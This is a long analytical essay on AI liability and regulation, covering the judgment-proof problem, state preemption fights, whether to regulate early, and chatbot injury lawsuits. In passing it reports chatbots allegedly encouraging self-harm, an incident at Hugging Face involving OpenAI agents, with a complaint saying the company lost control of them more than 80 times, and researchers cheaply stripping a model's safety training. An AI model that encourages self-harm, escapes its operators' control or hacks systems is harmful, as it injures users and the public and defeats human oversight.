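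In her account, liability prevents harm largely through investors. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks. If it admits that its product could cause a catastrophe it would have to pay for, investors will refuse to fund it, and the company won't build the product. This works only if investors believe the warning. Lonsdale says he is proud to be an investor in Anthropic, yet he regards the industry's warnings of existential risk as a dangerous attempt to shape policy. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so harm beyond the company's value doesn't affect their decision.

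### When a company cannot pay

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm and its developer is worth $50 billion. If the disaster happens, the developer goes bankrupt and pays only the $50 billion it has.

| | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss (0.1% of that) |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million |
| The developer | $50 billion | $50 million |

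Suppose also that $200 million of extra testing would eliminate the risk. The Hand formula requires the testing, because it costs less than the expected harm of $500 million. But a developer that cares only about its liability will skip it, because it would spend $200 million to save $50 million. The same is true of any precaution that costs between $50 million and $500 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it arises even if courts never make a mistake.

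Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the risk of prison for executives. But a company's value may collapse after a disaster, which leaves even less for the victims. The problem disappears for smaller harms. If the worst case were $5 billion, the same developer could pay in full, and liability would give it the right incentive.

An essay in Noema argues that courts should apply strict liability to the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems, as they already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. This would address a gap in negligence law, under which courts consider whether the developer took care in building the model, but rarely whether it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for harm even if it had taken care, but victims still couldn't collect more money than the developer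 has.

Defenders of liability often propose insurance. Dickinson suggests that people insure themselves against AI accidents, as they already do for car accidents and medical bills. This would compensate victims but give the developer no more reason to be careful. The developer could buy liability insurance, but has little reason to buy more than $50 billion of cover, since anything above that would protect only other people.

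A legislature could require developers to insure against the full $500 billion. A fair premium for the risk would be about $500 million. If the insurer waived it for developers that did the testing, a developer would save $500 million by spending $200 million. But someone would have to decide how much insurance each developer needs, and no single insurer could pay a $500 billion claim.

The same difficulty arose in American nuclear law. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors must each buy about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident they must all contribute to a shared fund. The act caps liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

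Punitive damages are another possible remedy. Weil proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller accidents that could have been much worse, to make up for the damages nobody could collect after a catastrophe. A shorter article by Weil, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who consider tort law a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives.

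In the example, the developer's expected liability is $450 million too low. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. A court could make up the $450 million by adding $45 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, since 1% of $45 billion is $450 million. The developer would have just enough to pay the $46 billion total. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 45 times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

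Mandatory insurance and punitive damages on this scale could restore the missing incentive, but both would require a large change in the law. An insurance mandate is also a form of advance regulation.

### What "normal technology" means

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI is ordinary, but they do not conclude that existing law is enough. They describe today's AI as a tool that people can control, and predict that its effects will take decades to unfold because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and not build policy around the prospect of an uncontrollable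 superintelligence.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. A lawyer might agree that present systems are tools but expect much faster change than predicted, or might accept the prediction and still want strict rules.

"AI as Normal Technology" allows that AI could have large effects, since it also counts electricity and the internet as normal. It supports some new policies, such as gathering better evidence about how people use AI and where it fails. But it opposes restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, arguing that this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

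In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply that people are already adopting AI unusually quickly, and that AI systems able to do AI research could break the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They also object to giving risks a low priority because those risks are speculative. In a later joint statement, the two sides agreed on some points, including that AI would no longer be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can.

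In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. But they call advanced AI "transformative" and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They take their first tests to suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

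They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They want to ask, for example, how regulators could make clinical trials faster, since trials may become the main delay if AI speeds up drug discovery. On this view, ordinary technology can require extensive legal reform, some of which would loosen existing rules.

Slow adoption would give courts and legislators more time to deal with harms that grow with use, such as biased hiring software. It would help less with harms that a single careless developer or attacker can cause. Kapoor and Narayanan propose to address those through resilience, which means stronger defences in computer security and elsewhere. Legislators would probably have to require or pay for some of these defences, because courts mostly act after someone has suffered a loss.

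### Where people who share the premise disagree

Even people who favor light regulation disagree about whether to trust courts. Dickinson wants judges to adapt general law case by case. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks judges and state governments lack the expertise to assign AI liability consistently, and he supports a federal moratorium partly to keep liability rules from varying by state. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that Frazier understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. If Frazier is right about judges, Sacks's position is harder to defend, because it relies on courts to discipline the companies.

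People who distrust agencies also disagree about policy. Lonsdale and Teachout both fear that large companies will capture a federal regulator, but Lonsdale wants less regulation and Teachout wants more enforcers. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley told AI experts that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus, one of the witnesses, answered that litigation can take a decade and that nobody knew which existing laws covered AI. Marcus says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

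The remaining disagreement is about the size of the worst plausible harm. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right and a developer could pay for the worst accident, relying on liability is a coherent policy for anyone who trusts the courts. If an accident could cost ten times what the developer is worth, liability alone will deter too little, however good the courts are. Calling AI ordinary doesn't settle which case applies, because nuclear reactors are an established technology and an accident at one can still cost more than its operator could pay.

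## If AI is new, should lawmakers wait or act early?

People who think existing law does not fit AI still have to decide when to change it. Some want legislators to wait until they know more about the technology, and others want rules before it spreads too far to control. Both groups start from the same uncertainty but disagree, mainly about which mistakes a country can correct later.

### The case for waiting

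*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics sent to the White House science office in late 2025, makes the economic case for waiting. It compares AI to electric power and the early commercial internet, whose uses nobody could have listed in advance. Legislators who write detailed rules for such a technology tend to make what economists call targeting errors. For instance, a rule on hiring software might cover a harmless tool that sorts applications by date but miss a chatbot that a manager asks for advice about candidates.

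Waiting also lets a legislature regulate later, with evidence from systems in use, while acting now may leave it stuck with its first guess. The center quotes Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who argue that bad rules last because a regulation has the force of law whether or not it works. If Amazon Prime had been a poor idea, by contrast, customers would have gone elsewhere and it would have disappeared.

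The center's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for the people on board unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents, companies had to warn passengers in writing, and injured people could sue. The center says this approach helped the industry grow while the agency gathered the flight data it needed to write good rules.

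The spaceflight precedent is weaker for AI than it looks. Space passengers sign a consent form, and the agency has protected people on the ground through licensing from the start. Someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack has not consented to that risk. Congress has also struggled to end the wait, extending the ban several times from its original 2012 expiration, most recently to 2028.

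The center also worries that each state will write its own rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. A company selling hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California faced three sets of definitions and duties. Developers can't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may in practice set the rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote there.

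The cost of complying with different state laws depends on what they require. If ten states ask a developer to publish its safety policy, one document that meets the strictest state's requirements may satisfy them all. Costs multiply when states require separate audits or incompatible designs. The center cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, but those laws apply to almost every business that keeps customer records, while laws on frontier models apply to a handful of developers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that uniform federal rules would be better in principle. It describes the burden on frontier developers as almost entirely hypothetical, because the main state laws mostly require companies to publish the kind of safety policy they already published voluntarily.

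### The attempt to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives tried to prevent a patchwork of state and local AI laws. Its budget bill, as quoted by Herbosch, would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and state laws that made AI easier to deploy. States could therefore have loosened their special rules for AI but not tightened them.

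In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal broadband money and considered shortening it to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ban. Republican lawmakers circulated new language in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not enact a ban.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, because only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises can displace it. The order instead directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains five main instructions:

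- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny the states concerned some of their remaining broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
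- White House advisers must draft a statute to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

The exceptions limit the draft statute but not the lawsuits. In August 2026, the Justice Department supported a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

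The order's chief example of a bad law was Colorado's 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination". The administration argued that the act might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices to consumers. No court had ruled by then, and the old act had been due to take effect at the end of June. In July the FTC proposed its policy statement, which still used the Colorado act as its example. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt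 state law.

At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption statute, and it was unclear whether a court would accept the FTC's theory. States had passed more AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June. A bipartisan draft bill from June, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have blocked state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but by November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, possibly alongside a federal standard.

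Like a liability shield, a ban on state AI laws is an AI-specific rule, so the argument from option value applies to it too. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely either to repeal a broad ban or to follow it with federal rules. They call the 2025 proposal unprecedented because Congress had never preempted nearly all state regulation of an emerging technology without first deciding how to regulate it. A state can undo its own mistake much more easily, as Colorado did. Herbosch adds that a moratorium would not give developers legal certainty, because opaque models would still cause problems in liability and discrimination law.

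The International Center for Law & Economics proposes that Congress preempt only state laws on how developers design, train and test models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud or discrimination. But the center wants wording as broad as that of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this wording barred states from using general consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. An AI law with similar wording would need an explicit exception for the general laws that the center relies on to protect the public.

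### The case for acting early

*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law review article by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, argues that governments should regulate AI as a technology and not only its uses. Regulators would oversee how developers design, train, test and release a system, as well as what a bank or an employer does with it. A company might need a licence before developing a new system or using one in a new setting.

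Supporters of starting early argue that developers can't ensure people will use a general-purpose system only as intended. They also argue that passing a separate law for each harm would be slow and leave gaps, while reviewing the system itself might catch a danger that no legislator had predicted.

One example from Arbel and colleagues is a language model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on further training and removed the safeguards. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Still, a law regulating uses would apply only to the person who misused the model, whereas a reviewer could have asked before release how easily the safeguards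 could be removed. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a developer publishes them, because anyone can copy them.

OpenAI once accidentally reversed a sign in its training code, and a model learned overnight to produce the text people liked least. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident. But OpenAI's researchers noticed the error when the run ended. The case is a better argument for a duty to report mistakes than for a licence before every training run.

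Widespread use can make a technology almost as hard to withdraw as published weights. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and that people depend on it by the time the harms are clear. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The government waited, but left most of that research to the industry. Refineries and engines came to depend on lead, and the United States did not finish removing it from fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

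For the gravest risks, Arbel and colleagues recommend a rule called maximin, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They don't think an AI catastrophe is likely, but they argue that nobody can estimate its probability well. They also argue that a later generation can speed up if caution turns out to have been unnecessary, but no one can reverse human extinction.

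Winter and Bullock reply that caution has terrible worst cases too. It could block a powerful AI system that might have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war, and developers in authoritarian countries would probably continue while democracies held back. They also blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. This works only if the useful system already exists, and they acknowledge the objection but don't think it justifies no regulation. Delay also does some permanent harm, because faster research later can't help a patient who died before a treatment arrived.

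### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when it is better to wait and when it is better to act early. Suppose there are two periods of a few years each and a 25% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. A dangerous system causes $12 billion of harm in each period unless a rule prevents it. The rule works perfectly but costs $2 billion per period in compliance and lost benefits, even if the system is safe. By the start of the second period, everyone knows whether the system is dangerous.

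Adopting the rule now looks worthwhile, because it would cost $2 billion per period and prevent an expected $3 billion of harm. If lawmakers adopt it now and can't repeal it, it costs $4 billion over the two periods. If they wait, the expected harm in the first period is $3 billion. They then adopt the rule only if the system has proved dangerous, which adds an expected cost of $0.5 billion. Waiting is the better choice, with a total expected cost of $3.5 billion, even though the rule's expected benefits exceed its costs.

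In this example, the rule's expected benefits exceed its costs if the chance of danger is above about 17%, but waiting is still the better choice until the chance reaches about 29%. The gap reflects the option value of waiting. Its size depends on the assumptions, which the table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
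| None | $4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Lawmakers can repeal the early rule if the system proves safe | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Harm that starts in the first period continues whatever lawmakers do later | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Lawmakers who wait pass no rule until the second period is over | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| The technology changes, and the early rule prevents nothing in the second period | $7 billion | $3.5 billion |

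Waiting has no advantage if lawmakers can easily repeal an early rule. An expiry date would help, and the International Center for Law & Economics recommends one for any future AI regulation. But the rule must also let people learn whether an AI system is safe, and a complete ban on releasing the system might prevent that.

Waiting loses its advantage when harm can't be undone, and acting early becomes the better choice at a 17% chance of danger instead of 29%. Waiting also loses its advantage when legislators are too slow, because by the time they pass a rule, developers may have moved on to systems it doesn't cover. The worst option is an early rule that the technology overtakes, which costs $7 billion, compared with an expected $6 billion for never regulating.

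Under maximin, the 25% chance of danger would not matter. In the same example, acting now costs at most $4 billion, while waiting could cost $14 billion if the system turned out to be dangerous. Maximin therefore favours acting now, and would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million. This makes maximin a poor way to choose between losses a country can absorb. It is easier to defend for a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate, which is the case Arbel and colleagues have in mind.

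### How early statutes go out of date

California nearly adopted a rule that advances in AI would soon have made outdated. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best models available. The final training run for the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock note that the legislature would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure start-ups that the law would not affect them.

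They describe a similar problem in the European Union's AI Act. The act lets a regulator decide much of what counts as a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", but the act itself attaches the duties to models, not to the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that come with it.

Both problems come from writing fixed details into a statute, so they are weaker objections to acting early in general. A legislature can set the aim and let an agency update the definition. But this gives unelected officials power over an important industry, and American courts have recently limited how much of this power Congress can delegate.

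### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course that they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. The proposal assumes that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It also assumes that governments will have to oversee them eventually and will need years to prepare.

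Most of the measures would give governments information or expertise. Developers would report test results and security measures to a federal agency, and outside auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety policies. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, help companies protect model weights from theft, and pay enough to hire experts. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

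The "radical" part is the spending. They argue that if a measure has even a 5% chance of helping with so large a transition, governments should pay for it and worry only about costs to innovation. This goes too far, since the same reasoning would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping, and public money has other uses. The cheaper measures can be justified without this argument. In the worked example, suppose legislators would act in time with company reports but too late without them. If the reports cost $0.2 billion, they reduce the expected cost of waiting from $6 billion to $3.7 billion.

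Reports of past harm are less useful when the harm is permanent. To prevent such harm, governments need tests before release and the power to act on the results. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broad new emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's use of national security powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. But without such powers, even a well-informed government would have to ask Congress for a new law during a crisis.

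Their best answer is the conditional rule, which a legislature passes in advance but which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a statute might require developers to get approval before release once tests show that models can carry out a certain kind of attack without help. The legislature would have time to debate the restriction, and it wouldn't apply to developers until tests showed the danger.

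The main difficulty is then choosing the trigger. The Institute for Law & AI also describes an "automatability trigger" on a page headed *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026), meant as a compromise between people who want rules now and people who want to wait. A safety rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. In the institute's example, a rule against exporting dangerous models would start when software could identify them with error rates of no more than 1%, at no more than $10,000 per check. The secretary of commerce would decide when software had met that standard, and the institute concedes that a secretary who opposed regulation could put off the decision. The trigger also assumes that models too weak to automate compliance are too weak to do serious damage, but a model could become good at hacking before it became good at compliance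 work.

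## Is an AI system a product in liability law?

People who say a chatbot injured them or their children are already suing, while legislators argue about timing. In many of these cases, the parties dispute whether the chatbot is a product. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, notes that AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools. The plaintiffs' lawyers compare them to defective goods.

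### What turns on the word "product"

A company that provides a service usually has to pay for an injury only if it was careless, but the maker of a product must pay for injuries caused by some defects even if it was careful. Companies that supplied components can also be liable.

American product law is milder than this suggests. It recognises three kinds of defect, and most states are truly strict about only the first:

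- **Manufacturing defect:** the item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in the glass. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent.
- **Design defect:** every item is dangerous in the same way. Most states look for a reasonable alternative design and weigh its cost against the risk, much as under the Hand formula.
- **Warning defect:** the maker knew or should have known of a risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced.

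Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot gets answers from the same weights, so no customer receives a copy with a flaw that the others lack. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that most harmful outputs come from training, so lawyers usually class them as design defects. The manufacturing defect category covers faults such as a bad sensor. Even if a court accepts that an AI system is a product, a claimant alleging a design defect may still have to prove something close to negligence.

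### One injury and four claims

Suppose a fifteen-year-old talks to a chatbot every night for several months. He tells it that he wants to hurt himself, and after some sympathetic replies it encourages him to do it. He does, and survives with lasting injuries. His family has the chat logs, while the developer has the training data, the test results and any earlier complaints.

| Claim | What the family must prove | Where opacity gets in the way |
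|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the boy a duty and skipped a reasonable precaution that would probably have prevented the injury | Whether more testing or different training would have changed these replies |
| Manufacturing defect | The chatbot departed from its intended design, and this caused the injury | Nobody has a blueprint to compare the weights with |
| Design defect | A safer design was available at a reasonable cost and would have prevented the injury | Hardly at all for age checks, but severely for changes to training |
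| Failure to warn | The developer should have known of the risk, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Hardly at all, though the developer holds the evidence of what it knew |

The family's best argument for a manufacturing defect is that the model departed from the developer's own policy, which probably forbids it to encourage self-harm. The developer will answer that the policy is an aim and that the model is exactly what the training run produced. If courts accepted the family's argument, developers would be strictly liable for almost every breach of their own policies, and the companies with the vaguest policies would be the safest from lawsuits.

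A design claim is more promising because several safer designs don't require anyone to understand the model. The developer could have checked the boy's age, ended the conversation, alerted a parent or referred him to a crisis line. The family would find it much harder to argue that the developer should have trained the model to agree with users less. They would have to show that the retrained model would have answered differently in this conversation and still been useful, which even the developer might not know without training one.

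In states that judge a product by what a reasonable consumer would expect, the family may need no technical evidence, since few parents expect a homework assistant to encourage self-harm. A warning claim depends more on who would have read the warning. A parent who read it might have taken the phone away, but it would probably not have stopped a boy in crisis.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

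The leading American case has similar facts. Sewell Setzer was fourteen when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. He became attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether they would support a valid claim.

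The company argued that its app was a service. Florida's product law did not define "product" but listed examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway found that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, but that some treat the medium that carries them as one. In 2022, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

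Garcia made both kinds of allegation. She objected to expression, namely the sexual conversations and what the characters had said about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged design defects.

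The negligence claim also survived. Florida courts usually find no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway held that the defendants could still owe a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. So Garcia could have gone to trial even if the app had been a service.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the 1991 case about the mushroom encyclopedia, falls on the other side of Conway's line. Both readers needed liver transplants, but they lost their case. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It compared the charts to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. The readers' negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

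A chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of a drug resembles both the chart and the encyclopedia. The user relies on the number as a pilot relies on a chart, but reads it in a sentence, as in an encyclopedia. Under Conway's approach, the family could not sue over the answer as information, but might be able to sue over the same answer because the app had no check for dangerous doses.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman considers the line illusory. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is part of the developer's expression. This is persuasive for the characters' mannerisms, because a trained habit of speaking is both a design choice and a style of expression, but less so for age checks, which a company can add without changing anything a character says. Goldman thought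 the Constitution ruled out mandatory age checks "until we hear otherwise", and the Supreme Court has since upheld them for pornographic sites in Texas.

Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, relying on allegations that Google had contributed its own technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. Conway said that publishing similar technology would not have been enough. The ruling is therefore narrower than the rule Goldman fears, under which any company that licenses a model to others could become strictly liable for whatever they build with it. Goldman fears that companies would respond to such a rule by keeping their models to themselves.

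Other lawyers disagree about how far the ruling departs from earlier law. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) say the prevailing theory is that software is not a product, as the defendants had argued. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as the next step after the social media addiction cases, in which plaintiffs had attacked features such as endless scrolling rather than particular posts. Neither account treats the ruling as binding precedent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

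### The free speech defence

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but found that it had compared its characters to protected media such as video games without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform relies on an AI tool to determine which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

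The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the free speech organisation FIRE argues that developers make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model, and that its output transmits those decisions. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. Goldman thinks that strings of words are obviously speech and that the real question is who the speaker is.

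Developers have reasons to avoid that question. If the words are the developer's own, the developer has a strong claim to free speech but can hardly say that someone else provided them, as Section 230 requires. Goldman suggests that the defendants relied on listeners' rights to avoid saying whether they were publishers. A developer may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's output, but the more it stresses that it did not choose the words and could not predict them, the harder it is to present them as its message.

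Even a ruling that chatbot output is speech would not end these suits. Defamation and fraud are committed with words, and the Georgia court in Mark Walters's case applied defamation law to ChatGPT's output. Such a ruling would weaken claims about what a chatbot said more than claims about missing age checks or reporting tools.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the injury suits over ChatGPT are still at the complaint and motion stage. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a San Francisco suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, filed three more there in October, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, a claim that does not require ChatGPT to be a product.

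A Florida case extends the argument from users to the people they hurt. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. In its motion to dismiss, summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument is weaker if the court follows the Florida precedent that Conway used, because OpenAI would then need to have foreseen only a general zone of risk, not his particular plan. But courts are usually more reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime than for an injury to its own customer.

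State governments have mostly relied on law other than product liability. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Their central allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users. A claim that a company misled its customers works the same way for a product, a service or a book.

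In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

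The state sued under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Product liability would have been a poor fit because it generally applies only to things a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. Public nuisance law covers activities that endanger the community, whether or not the defendant sells anything. It is centuries old, so the state can call the models unusually dangerous and still rely on an ordinary rule.

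### American statutes and bills

Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself against a lawsuit over harm from the system by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The statute applies specifically to AI, but its purpose is to keep AI within the ordinary liability rules. It probably changes few results, because tort law has never clearly recognised the defence it bars.

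The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and would void contract terms that waive this liability. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

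New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 covers only chatbots but goes further. Giella reports that providers would have to make sure their chatbots do not injure users, and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. American courts have used similar language about care since the 1960s, but they also require the product to be defective. Read literally, the New Jersey duty would apply even to a chatbot with no defect, making the law stricter for chatbots than for dangerous products such as chainsaws. According to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, an Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. It was still there in mid-November.

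The Hugging Face break-in led to a US Senate hearing on 30 September. Hawley, who chaired it, wanted developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He said, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that this position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

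Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would create both civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's two main rules. People who operate an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.

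The bill has not passed either and faces the same January deadline. It would hold developers to a negligence standard, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would not have to pay for damage its agent caused. This is much milder than Hawley's slogan, but the bill addresses a real gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offered some ways to hold companies responsible, but that hacking offences are hard to apply when no human intended the intrusion.

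### How Europe made software a product

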